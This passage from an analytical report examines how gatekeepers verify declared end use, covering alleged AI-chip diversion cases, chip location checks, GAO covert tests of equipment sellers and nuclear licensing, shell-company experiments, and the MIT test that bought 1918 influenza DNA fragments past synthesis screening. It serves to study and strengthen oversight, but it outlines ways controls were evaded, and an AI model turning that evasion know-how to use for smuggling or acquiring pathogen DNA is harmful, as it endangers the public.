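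Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang was a fugitive when the indictment became public. Sun's plea doesn't prove the case against Liaw or Chang.

If the allegations are true, this declaration was also false from the start. Unlike the Texas case, this one involves people who worked for the seller, Liaw and Chang. A compliance team learns much of what it knows about a customer from its own sales staff, and here senior colleagues allegedly helped write the customer's answers.

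### The Singapore servers

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip-off. Servers from Dell and Super Micro had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. When the first three suspects appeared in court in early 2025, the home affairs minister didn't know whether the servers had gone on from there, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*.

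Between November 2023 and February 2025, three officers of the Aperia group of companies allegedly lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus by saying that one of the group's companies would be the end user of the servers (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). An earlier version of the charges concerned a promise to Super Micro to transfer the servers only to the authorised recipients (Singapore Law Watch, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*). Another defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would hold its servers and lease them to others.

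In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers. Two companies where he held senior posts allegedly bought them from Aperia International in 41 transactions (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). If so, Aperia wasn't the end user of those servers. Six companies also face charges. The four people charged earlier hadn't entered pleas by July (*Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*, 2026), and the allegations remain unproven.

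The fraud charges against the first four people each carry up to 20 years in prison. They concern alleged lies to suppliers, so prosecutors can bring them without showing that a server reached China. Prosecutors still have to show that the statements were false when the defendants made them. They allege that Li's statement about leasing was a lie from the start, but that may be harder to prove because it was a prediction and his plans could have changed afterwards.

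### What the cases have in common

In all three cases, a real company placed the order and paid for it, but lied about what would happen to the goods afterwards. The lie is hard to detect from the paperwork because the details a seller can confirm, namely the buyer's registration, address and bank details, may all be genuine. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) found similar features across five American prosecutions, including companies that appeared legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

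A buyer's address may also be a poor guide to where the hardware is. Singapore's government told parliament in 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of the company's revenue, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia billed other sales to businesses in Singapore, but those goods never entered the country. This can be legal, so an honest multinational and a smuggler may both give a billing address far from the chips.

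Court records probably over-represent declarations that were false from the start. A company might buy chips for its own data centre, run short of money a year later and sell them to a broker. Re-exporting the chips to China without a licence would still break American law, but the company's original declaration would have been true, so investigators would have no false order form to find.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

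These cases show that buyers can obtain large amounts of hardware through false declarations. We would need to know how many buyers made declarations, and how many false ones went undiscovered, to estimate how often buyers lie. Both the Singapore case and the New Jersey search began with tips to the authorities, so a smuggling ring that nobody reports might never be prosecuted.

Official totals don't show how many cases involved AI chips bought under false end-use declarations. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that its investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies in fiscal 2025, but its list includes a heroin dealer who used drones and a man who smuggled stolen vehicles. Indictments rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025, which the bureau credits to tougher enforcement.

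Even a complete count of the buyers who lied could mislead, because some buy far more than others. If one buyer in a hundred lied and that buyer ordered half the chips, the rate would be 1% counted by buyer and 50% counted by chip. The company in the Super Micro case allegedly handled about fifteen times as much hardware by value as Hsu and his associates did.

Hsu's order came to about $23,000 a chip. At that price, the $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 would contain about 22,000 chips. The real number is probably lower, because a complete server costs more per chip than the boards Hsu ordered. This rough estimate covers a few weeks of one alleged scheme, and the court papers don't show what share of all smuggling it represents.

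### What sellers have to ask

Under the bureau's customer guidance, exporters must look into any warning signs they notice, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs or equipment unsuitable for its stated destination. They also mustn't "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips. In practice, according to Avellar and Grunewald, most checks consist of collecting a company's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and accounts. Some exporters compare these with a business registry.

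The chipmaker often isn't the company that receives the buyer's end-use declaration. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through server manufacturers, distributors and small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server manufacturers aren't responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they knew it meant to divert them. This gives them a reason not to ask too many questions, which the rule against self-blinding is meant to counter. In October 2026, American officials reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's own checks (Dent 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

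The rules have changed often. The bureau added due-diligence requirements for advanced chips in January 2025 and issued guidance on preventing diversion in May. At the same time, it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip controls from the Biden administration, and announced plans to rescind it. Some data centres can receive chips under a general authorisation if they keep inventory logs and report twice a year. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department has since said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licences, with an exception for some organisations headquartered in the United States. Officials would then see the declared end use before chips left for those countries, whereas previously a buyer could avoid review by naming a customer in Thailand.

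### Comparing the declared use with the business

In a September 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald propose a way to check a customer's declared purpose. The customer would first declare its line of business, what it plans to run on the chips and where. An independent auditor would then compare the declaration with business registrations, annual reports and other public records. The auditor would question, for instance, why a small biology laboratory wanted an enormous amount of computing power. If the declaration matched the records, the provider would submit a form to the bureau attesting to the match.

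The bureau would first have to build an online system for the forms and a scheme for accrediting auditors. The proposal would limit the work by applying the check only to customers above a certain size. It favors auditors who know the country, because public records can be hard to get and customers can falsify the ones they submit.

The paper says that shell companies can defeat the check. A smuggler can set up or buy a company in a business that needs many chips, and the company's declaration will then match its records. The paper rates the check's effectiveness as "low", meaning that a moderately resourced adversary acting alone could get past it, and recommends it mainly for countries with little diversion or in combination with other checks.

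The cases support that rating. One of the accused companies in Singapore is Aperia Cloud Services, and a cloud company would be expected to buy servers. The name of another, Luxuriate Your Life, might have prompted more questions. If 98% of honest buyers and 80% of front companies passed (again, invented figures), the likelihood ratio would be about 0.82, so a pass would cut the odds of dealing with a front company by less than a fifth.

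Comparing the order with the buyer's physical capacity might work better. A company that buys $2.5 billion of servers needs space and a great deal of electricity to run them. Avellar and Grunewald similarly note that a building too small for the declared number of chips is evidence of a violation, even if the inspector has no list of serial numbers.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks test whether a chip is where the buyer declared it would be. Each advanced AI chip contains a secret key that identifies it. A trusted server at a known place can send the chip a challenge that can only be answered with this key, then time the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if a chip replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, the signal has gone at most 300 km each way. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

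A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location, since a busy network can delay an answer from the next building. Smugglers could also slow replies on purpose to hide where a chip is. Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private cables could make a chip seem closer than it is. This would work if the timing test assumed ordinary internet speeds. Anyone who took over a trusted server could fake the measurements.

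Still, a dummy server can't reply because it has no key, even if someone has moved the stickers onto it. The check is also cheap, costing under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have tested a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks for exported AI chips.

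The authors' ratings for this and other checks are their own judgement and don't come from tests.

| Check | What a pass shows | Rating | How a smuggler might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of business | The declared use is plausible for this company | Low | Set up or buy a suitable company |
| Export documents | The papers agree with each other | Low | Forge them |
| Deeper customer checks | No known owner is on a restricted list | Medium | Hide the owner behind companies missing from the database |
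| Inspection on site | The equipment seems to be there that day | High | Stage replicas |
| Returning a chip to a US embassy within 24–48 hours | The chip was probably in the country | High | Send a relabelled chip |
| Timed replies | A working chip is near a trusted server | High | Take over the server or manipulate the network |

The "high" rating for inspections seems generous after the Super Micro indictment, unless inspectors follow the paper's advice to check that the equipment works. Timed replies also have a gap, because a chip can't reply while it is in transit or in a warehouse. The bureau could narrow that gap by requiring buyers to switch on their chips by a set date, so that a missing reply would trigger a visit.

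### Remote users

A chip can stay where the buyer promised and still be used by someone else. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could pass every location check while renting its chips over the internet to a customer in China. The effect is the same as when an approved user lends out an account.

American export rules didn't directly regulate such cloud access as of July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The bureau can attach conditions on cloud use to a chip export licence. Americans may also need a licence to help train an AI model if they know it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a country under a US arms embargo. That rule depends on what the provider knows, and a provider learns little from a remote customer with a harmless cover story. The Remote Access Security Act, which was still before Congress, would let the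 bureau regulate remote access where it threatens national security or foreign policy. The bureau could then require cloud providers to verify their users, perhaps with the same line-of-business check.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest auditing how much computing each cloud customer uses. The provider would multiply the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed in use and the running time. A thousand chips that each perform up to 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% for 30 days, would perform about 10^24 operations. An auditor could compare that total with what the customer's declared project should need. Customers could split their work between providers to stay under a threshold, so Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They note that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not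 need an exceptional amount of computing, so the total could look normal.

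## What happens when investigators lie to gatekeepers on purpose?

In a covert test, authorised investigators invent an applicant or a purpose and see whether the gatekeeper accepts it. They know the declaration is false, so every acceptance is an error. If the gatekeeper accepts 20 out of 100 invented applicants, its false acceptance rate for applicants of that kind is about 20%. By contrast, an inspector who visits a buyer has to judge whether the buyer told the truth from evidence such as an unanswered phone call or a missing server, and may get it wrong.

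### Military equipment

Between May 2008 and June 2009, GAO investigators posed as customers of American companies that sold sensitive military and dual-use equipment. They used a fictitious company with a website and rented mailboxes. Kutz (2009), in *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, told Congress that they bought ten items, borrowed another and confirmed they could have bought a twelfth. The items included a motion sensor suitable for smart bombs and a medical switch that can also detonate nuclear weapons.

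The sellers had no legal duty to investigate a buyer, because the law controlled exports of these goods but not sales within the United States. Some asked about the end use anyway, and at least four accepted a false end-use statement. To get the motion sensor, the investigators wrote that they would use it for research and development and wouldn't export it. The manufacturer thought documenting the sale was enough.

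When sellers did check something, it was rarely how the buyer intended to use the item. The seller of a computer for F-16 engines ran a public-records search on the fictitious buyer and saw nothing suspicious. A body-armour seller noticed that the delivery and billing addresses differed, so it phoned the credit card company, which confirmed that the card was valid, although the buyer and his military ID were fictitious.

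Another manufacturer told GAO that the purchase had shown none of the Commerce Department's published warning signs, and Kutz agreed. Staff who know the warning signs will catch careless buyers, but a careful buyer may not show any. Real smugglers had already used similar stories, including two men who said that switches of the same kind were for medical use and then arranged to send them to Pakistan. One of the men received a three-year sentence in 2005.

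Some sellers were also keen to do business. One sold night-vision equipment only to the military and police, but it signed up the fictitious company as a dealer, which got around the restriction. Another lent the investigator two military radios after seeing a driver's licence and offered him a job selling them.

These purchases don't give an acceptance rate, because the testimony lists no refusals. The investigators might have approached 12 sellers or 50. The consequences the testimony reports fell on individual companies. One distributor sold infrared flags, which soldiers wear so that their own side can recognise them at night, without asking for a military ID. Its contract with the manufacturer required that check, and the manufacturer stopped it from selling the flags.

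### Radioactive material

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the possession of radioactive material in the United States, though most states run their own licensing under agreements with the NRC. Hospitals use such material to treat cancer, and construction companies use it in moisture gauges. Terrorists could use it in a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with explosives.

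In February 2007, GAO investigators sent almost identical licence applications from two invented companies, one to the NRC and one to a state regulator. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how an NRC examiner phoned to point out gaps in the paperwork, such as a missing certification that the company would bring its machines back to its office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the certification and had a licence about four weeks after applying. The state examiner said she would visit before granting a licence, so the investigators withdrew that application.

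The NRC had given its examiners 12 ways of checking new applicants, such as searching for the company online. But an examiner who saw no reason for suspicion could skip them, so a competent liar was the least likely to be checked. Contacting the state's company register, another of the 12, wouldn't have exposed the investigators, because they had incorporated both companies.

The investigators then altered the licence, and two suppliers agreed to sell them more than the NRC had allowed. One offered a volume discount.

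The NRC suspended this kind of licensing when it learned of the test, and issued new guidance within two weeks. The NRC (2007) stated that every new applicant for such material would get a visit or have to appear in person. In 2008 it also suspended its "good faith presumption", under which examiners had assumed applicants were honest.

A review panel pointed out that the investigators had known every step the NRC would take because the agency published its procedure (Government Executive, *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials*, 2008). The panel recommended removing details that could help a malicious applicant. That could make it harder for honest applicants to prepare, and some checks don't depend on secrecy. For example, an applicant who knows that an inspector is coming still needs an office.

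GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports a test of the new rules. Investigators invented three companies, leased a unit for each and left it empty, so that a careful visit would show the companies were fake. Two regulators refused a licence. One couldn't confirm the work history of the company's supposed safety officer and asked for business documents that the company didn't have. The other wanted to "see everything that is in place right before you go into business".

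An official at the third regulator accepted the company's promises to build secure storage, set up safety procedures and hire qualified staff once it had the licence, and handed the licence over at the end of the visit. Another regulator had insisted on seeing all of these first, so its officials could check them instead of relying on promises.

The regulator that granted the licence had used the longest and most detailed application form of the three and had satisfactory marks in every area of its latest NRC review. One of the two that refused had recently been under closer supervision because of problems with its licensing staff. Three cases are weak evidence, but they give little reason to trust a long form or a good review score.

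The investigators again altered the licence and got two sellers to agree to supply more than the original permitted. The NRC retrained inspectors and, in 2019, updated the checklists for visits.

In a test GAO reported in 2022, investigators bypassed the regulators by forging licences. Two domestic sellers accepted forgeries, but another order failed because the licence was recognisably fraudulent, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The test examined whether sellers check that a licence is real, not whether regulators can detect a false purpose. But careful vetting by regulators achieves little if sellers accept forged licences.

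The NRC then drafted a rule that would have made sellers confirm such licences with a regulator. Its commissioners split two to two in March 2024, so the rule went no further (GAO, *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, 2024). As of June 2026, the NRC still hadn't added the security features that GAO wanted on licences (GAO, *Priority Open Recommendations*, 2026).

| GAO test | Attempts | Successes | What investigators declared | What gatekeepers checked |
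|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences, 2007 | 2 | 1 (the other withdrawn) | A company needed machines containing radioactive material | The NRC checked the paperwork; the state planned a visit |
| Equipment, 2009 | Unknown | 12 | Often a harmless use and no plan to export | Payment and sometimes ID |
| Licences, 2016 | 3 | 1 | A company would build secure premises and hire staff | All three visited; two asked for proof |
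| Orders, reported 2022 | At least 3 | 2 | The buyer held a licence | One forgery was spotted |

GAO and the NRC disagree mainly about how much these results matter. In 2007 the NRC said that a dirty bomb made from the machines would give people about as much radiation as a CAT scan. GAO's 2024 report puts more weight on evacuation, clean-up and lost business, and cites government laboratory studies that estimated the cost of an attack at $24–30 billion. NRC staff had estimated that tracking these materials and their licences in national databases would cost about $11 million, then $1.7 million a year.

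Over ten years that comes to about $28 million. If an attack would cost $24 billion, the databases would break even if they had about a 1 in 860 chance of preventing one over the decade. The NRC's staff judged that the risk didn't justify the expense, but the commission bases its security rules on deaths and radiation injuries, so most of the $24 billion wouldn't count.

### Thousands of emails about shell companies

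A shell company has no real business but can hold bank accounts and property, so criminals use shell companies to hide who owns money. FATF's rules require that authorities be able to trace each one to its real owner, so firms that set up companies have to identify their customers.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms did so. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The consultants gave common reasons for wanting a company, such as limiting liability, paying less tax and keeping their affairs confidential. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and parts of the wording, so some firms heard from a low-risk customer and others from someone who looked like a corrupt official or a terrorist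 financier.

Nearly half of the firms failed to collect the legally required identification, according to BYU News' *No ID needed to form a shell company, study finds*. A figure like this depends heavily on how researchers treat firms that don't reply. Suppose that out of 100 firms, 40 never answer, 30 ask for a passport and 30 reply without asking for one. The failure rate is 50% of the firms that replied but 30% of all the firms emailed. Firms may stay silent because they spotted the risk or just because they are busy.

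Firms mostly didn't apply stricter checks to riskier customers, though they should have. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that when an email suggested a link to terrorism, fewer firms offered an anonymous company, but fewer also asked for proper identification. Signs of corruption reduced both replies and compliance with the rules. Some firms probably just stopped replying to worrying customers, which protects the firm but leaves the customer free to try another. Firms were also less likely to follow the rules when the customer offered to pay extra.

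The random assignment is the experiment's main strength. Inspectors choose suspicious buyers, so they can't easily tell how a gatekeeper treats the others. Here the same kinds of firm received high-risk and low-risk requests, so any difference in their answers must come from the request or from chance. If firms treat both kinds of request alike, their checks have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and don't help separate high-risk customers from low-risk ones. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes the firms as largely insensitive to customer risk.

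But the experiment stopped once a firm had said which documents it wanted. A firm that asked for a passport scan counted as compliant, whether or not it would have noticed a forged one. The experiment therefore measured whether firms asked for proof of identity, and a firm could pass without questioning the stated reason for wanting a company.

In a second round in 2020 and 2021, investigators made 5,400 approaches about shell companies, using a pool of over 6,000 firms. Governments had tightened the rules since the first round, but early results showed no improvement in compliance, which may even have fallen. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so a small change is hard to interpret. Rules may still matter, since offshore financial centres, which had tightened their ownership laws, did better in the first round than comparable onshore countries.

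The researchers also ran a companion experiment, Banking Bad, in which they asked for corporate bank accounts. It accounted for more than two-thirds of the 18,710 emails they sent to company-formation firms in the second round. Findley and colleagues left these emails out of their comparison because asking for a bank account isn't directly comparable to asking for a company.

### What the successful lies had in common

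In most of the successful GAO tests, the gatekeeper relied on information from the applicant. The NRC accepted a fax as evidence that a company would use its office properly, and equipment sellers accepted a signed form as evidence of the end use. When attempts failed, it was usually because someone wanted to see the premises or confirm a person's history elsewhere. The number of questions alone doesn't explain the difference, as the case of the regulator with the longest form shows.

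Several gatekeepers also confirmed a fact that had little to do with the lie. A working credit card shows that someone can pay, and an incorporated company shows that someone filed the paperwork. Such checks can make a reviewer more confident while providing little evidence that the declared purpose is true.

Approval from one gatekeeper could also weaken the next one's checks. Sellers of radioactive material saw a licence and assumed that a regulator had already checked the buyer's purpose. Similarly, the night-vision seller's agreement left it to the dealer to check who would use the equipment. An AI company that relies on a university to vet the university's researchers could make the same mistake if the university assumes that the company is vetting them.

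### How far the results go

GAO's samples are too small to give a reliable acceptance rate. Even if the three applications in the 2016 test had been a random sample, one approval in three would be consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. They weren't random, since GAO chose states that issued many licences, including one with a history of weaknesses. The test still proves that the gate could fail, which is very important if a single failure could be a disaster. A real attacker could also apply to many regulators and would need only one approval.

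The testers differ from real attackers in some ways that make them more likely to succeed and others that make them less likely. GAO has professional investigators, and one of them took radiation safety training for the 2007 application. Few criminals would prepare so well. But GAO also left its premises bare in 2016 and withdrew in 2007 when an examiner proposed a visit, while a determined attacker might have rented and furnished an office.

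Old tests also measured the rules in force at the time. An applicant for a radioactive materials licence now faces checks that didn't exist in 2007, partly because GAO got a licence without them. A test result becomes out of date once the gatekeeper changes its checks in response, so regulators need to repeat tests to find out whether the changes worked.

Even a large, recent test would estimate only the share of lies that the gatekeeper catches, not how many real applicants lie. A gate that admits 40% of liars might face one liar a year or a thousand. To estimate the total, the gatekeeper can divide the number of false declarations it has found among real applicants by the share of lies it caught in the test. This assumes that real liars are about as easy to catch as the testers, which is doubtful when the testers are professionals.

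### Testing an AI company's gate

Investigators have already tested sellers of synthetic DNA by lying to them, but it is unclear whether anyone has published a comparable test of an AI trusted-access programme. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report doesn't describe one.

The test would be fairly easy to set up. Volunteers could apply under their real names with real IDs and lie only about what they planned to do, so the result would show what the gate adds beyond checking identity. A few senior staff at the company could keep a list of the volunteers and block their access after approval, so that nobody received a dangerous capability. The reviewers would have to be kept from knowing which applications were tests, or they would read them more carefully than usual.

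If the company approved 20 of 100 such applications, the acceptance rate for liars of this kind would probably be between 13% and 29%. The company would also need applications from honest people with similar qualifications to measure false refusals.

Some approved volunteers could then use a closely supervised account for harmless tasks that contradict their declared purpose. A volunteer who had promised to test only their own company's software might probe a practice network labeled with another company's name. The AI company could measure how many of these mismatches its monitoring caught and how long it took to catch them.

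## Do DNA sellers establish what an order is for?

Scientists can order a gene by entering its sequence on a company's website, and the company mails them the DNA. A few sequences come from dangerous viruses or code for toxins, so many companies check orders before filling them. But under the industry's usual procedure, staff ask customers what the DNA is for only if something else about the order worries them.

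### How companies screen an order

The US health department published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe a procedure with four main steps:

1. The company confirms who the customer is, checks foreign customers against lists of barred parties, and looks for red flags, meaning signs of an improper user, use or destination.
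2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known organisms. It flags the order if part of the sequence is closer to a controlled pathogen or toxin than to anything else.
3. If either check raises a concern, staff ask about the intended use and try to verify the answer.
4. If they still have doubts, they contact the FBI.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has a similar protocol. The original version required every customer to give an institution, a shipping address and contact details, but only buyers of controlled sequences had to say how they would use them. Since 2017, members have promised to sell such sequences only to genuine laboratories "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research".

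This procedure spares most honest customers any questions, but it makes the purpose check depend on the sequence check. If the software misses 30% of dangerous sequences and the customers' details look normal, even a perfect interview would stop only 70% of the people who order them to cause harm.

### What counts as evidence of legitimacy

Companies judge customers by their publications, their employer and whether they appear on sanctions lists, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA security projects. The 2010 guidance added references as an option for customers with no institution or publications. A company can also ask the customer's institution whether its biosafety officer or committee has approved the work.

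| Evidence | How a company can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Institution and address | Look up the organisation | Whether the customer works there, and whether it has a laboratory |
| Publication record | Read the papers | Whether the customer is the person who wrote them |
| Reference | Contact the referee | Whether the referee is honest and knows the project |
| Biosafety approval | Contact the officer or committee | Whether the customer will keep to the approved work |
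| Stated use | Compare it with the customer's other work | Whether the customer will do what they say |

A DNA seller can consult company registers and journals without trusting the customer, because they exist independently of the order. The value of a reference or a biosafety approval depends on what the person giving it knows and how the seller obtains it. A customer can forge an approval letter, but will find it harder to impersonate a university's biosafety officer if the seller looks up the officer's phone number itself.

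Honest customers can have trouble producing this evidence too. When the health department drafted its guidance, some people asked it to let refused customers appeal. It declined, according to Epstein and colleagues, because companies already reserved the right to turn down orders for many reasons. It also rejected a shared list of approved customers, which would have needed constant updating and required companies to reveal their customers.

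### The 1918 influenza test

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered pieces of the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed more than 50 million people. Of the 38 companies they tried, 36 shipped the pieces. The peer-reviewed account, *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026), reports that the companies together supplied enough to make the virus several times over. Some also shipped pieces of the gene for ricin, a poison.

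The customer used a pseudonym, had no publications in molecular biology, and gave the office address of a nonprofit that has no laboratory. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that the customer had falsely claimed to work there and had no ties to influenza research. The paper mentions no cover story about what the DNA was for, presumably because the companies hardly ever asked.

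The FBI approved the test, according to Esvelt, and the team ordered only from companies in countries that US officials had agreed to. Each purchase was legal, because US law controls the virus's intact genome but not pieces of it. The team assembled harmless equivalents to show that someone could join the pieces. It told the companies about the results more than 90 days before making them public.

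The team had disguised the sequences, but designed the orders so that any company following the 2010 guidance should have recognised them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus* quotes the team's first report, in which the researchers called them "lightly disguised orders".

The 38 companies were not a random sample, and none was Chinese, although Edison and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies have 40% of the world market. If the sample had been random, the fact that 36 companies shipped would suggest that between 82% and 99% of all companies would have done so. The team also sent no orders from genuine influenza laboratories. If such orders were always filled, the likelihood ratio for a filled order would be 36/38, or about 0.95, so a filled order would be almost no evidence of whether the customer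 was honest.

Other people have bought DNA with similarly weak credentials. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a short piece of the smallpox genome in the name of an invented company, for delivery to a house in London. In 2025 a company sent a short piece of the Ebola genome to the IFP authors' office in a shared workspace without asking any questions.

### Did the companies miss the sequence or fail to ask?

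The guidance advised companies that recognised a dangerous sequence to ask the institution's biosafety officer whether the customer had a legitimate research need. A company that shipped might have missed the sequence, or recognised it and not asked. Edison and colleagues say they couldn't tell which happened at most of the companies, but a few cases are clearer.

| What happened | What failed |
|---|---|
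| Several consortium members said they had recognised the pieces but shipped them because each was legal and harmless alone | Testing of purpose |
| One company asked for a biosafety officer's confirmation when it detected ricin, but shipped influenza pieces without comment | Probably sequence screening, for influenza |
| In a later test, eight American companies outside the consortium all shipped undisguised influenza pieces | Either one, but disguise can't explain it |
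| Most other companies shipped without asking for authorisation | Unknown |

The later test took place several weeks after law enforcement was due to speak to the companies about the first. None of the eight asked for authorisation, verified the customer's identity or reported the order.

The company that spotted the ricin was the only one of the 36 to ask for evidence of authorisation from a third party. The test shows how rarely companies asked for such evidence, but not how well they would have judged it. The shell-company experiment had a similar limit. If the DNA companies had asked for such evidence, the MIT customer would have had to invent a biosafety officer at a nonprofit with no laboratory, which many companies might have caught.

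Consortium members told the team that they couldn't hold up orders for legal fragments without losing customers to less careful competitors. They also have no way to see what a customer has ordered elsewhere. Companies have an interest in blaming the market, but the consortium has asked Congress to regulate the industry, which makes its explanation more believable. The request isn't conclusive evidence, since rules can also burden a company's smaller rivals. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, where an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks of US screening policy.

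Esvelt testified that companies don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people but have "no one to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate". US authorities do keep records for the intact virus. A laboratory that holds it must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, show that its facilities are suitable, have its staff vetted and keep a strict inventory.

Edison and colleagues want to extend a lighter version of this system to fragments. Researchers would register the sequences they need and either describe their research or upload an institution's approval. DNA companies could check the registration automatically, but a description of the research would still be a self-declared purpose unless an official examined it.

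### Stress tests with different customers

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), which is separate from the companies' consortium, planned a more informative test for 2024 and 2025. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a design that varies both the customer and the riskiness of the sequence. It also covers the follow-up questions companies ask.

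Varying both the customer and the sequence's disguise can separate failures of customer checks from failures of sequence screening. If a company ships a dangerous sequence to a well-known virologist but refuses it to a stranger with an office address, it must have recognised the sequence, and its customer check must have some value. If it ships to both, sending an undisguised version can help show whether it screens sequences at all. The MIT team used one kind of customer throughout, so it couldn't compare how companies treat different customers.

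EBRC planned an anonymised report to brief companies, officials and other interested groups, but no results were public as of June 2026. IFP's authors worked on one of EBRC's studies and reviewed evidence from two others. They say the researchers withheld all three to avoid exposing weaknesses. They also say that the MIT test's methods were hotly debated, but that the unpublished studies support its broad conclusion that current screening wouldn't stop a determined buyer. Outsiders can't check this claim, or find out whether companies were better at spotting suspicious customers than suspicious sequences.

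### What a customer check costs

Software for screening sequences is cheap, and some of it is free. Checking customers costs more because staff have to look people up and sometimes write to them. In a study that IFP cites, a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. An order for a gene typically costs $70 to $210, so the human check would equal 7% to 20% of the price of a single order and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

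Companies argued about the cost of expert review long before these tools existed. In 2009, according to Epstein and colleagues, two of the largest DNA makers proposed replacing expert review with an automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. Critics said this would be less effective than what many companies already did, and the two makers soon dropped the idea.

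The $1.18 pays for a check of the customer's standing, such as whether they have a real employer and relevant publications. A company can do this check once and reuse the result for later orders. Purpose can change with every order, so a company that wanted to test it properly would have to do so each time, at least for dangerous sequences. It would also have to wait for someone at the customer's institution to reply, and the business lost to a delay of several days could cost it more than a $14 review.

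IFP reports that nobody is yet known to have built a biological weapon with synthetic DNA. Companies therefore have little commercial reason to spend money on checks, and there is no record from which to estimate how many real customers lie about their purpose.

### What biosafety approvals and attestations can show

US guidelines call for research institutions to set up biosafety committees, which oversee the containment and review of work with synthetic genetic material. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt argues that companies should ship hazardous sequences only to legitimate researchers whose work a biosafety authority has approved. This rule would have stopped the MIT customer unless they had forged an approval. It would do less to stop a researcher with a genuine approval who secretly planned something else.

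Asking biosafety officers to vouch for more orders could also make them check each one less carefully. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Esvelt as saying that new US screening rules will greatly increase these officers' workload. An officer with fifty requests waiting may confirm only that the researcher works at the university.

Institutions also make statements to the agencies that fund them. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research. In Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, says the policy will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such research. The people who know most about a project will therefore supply much of the information about its dangers, and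 they may lose money or time if they describe it as risky. Two years earlier, Esvelt complained that the funding agencies had the same conflict of interest because they regulated themselves.

It is unclear whether anyone has audited the accuracy of institutions' attestations about purpose. The closest evidence is about DNA companies, which attested to their own screening under a US framework released in 2024. According to IFP, later covert tests found that some companies that claimed to screen didn't do it well enough, but the results are unpublished. A company's screening procedures are easier to test than a scientist's plans. If some of the companies' attestations were unreliable, there is little reason to accept institutions' attestations about purpose without checking them.

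### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. It applies to anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

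- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders to the authorities
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also run covert tests of suppliers and screening systems, so a company's word will no longer be enough. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to watch what their staff buy, but it may also tempt them not to report violations they discover themselves.

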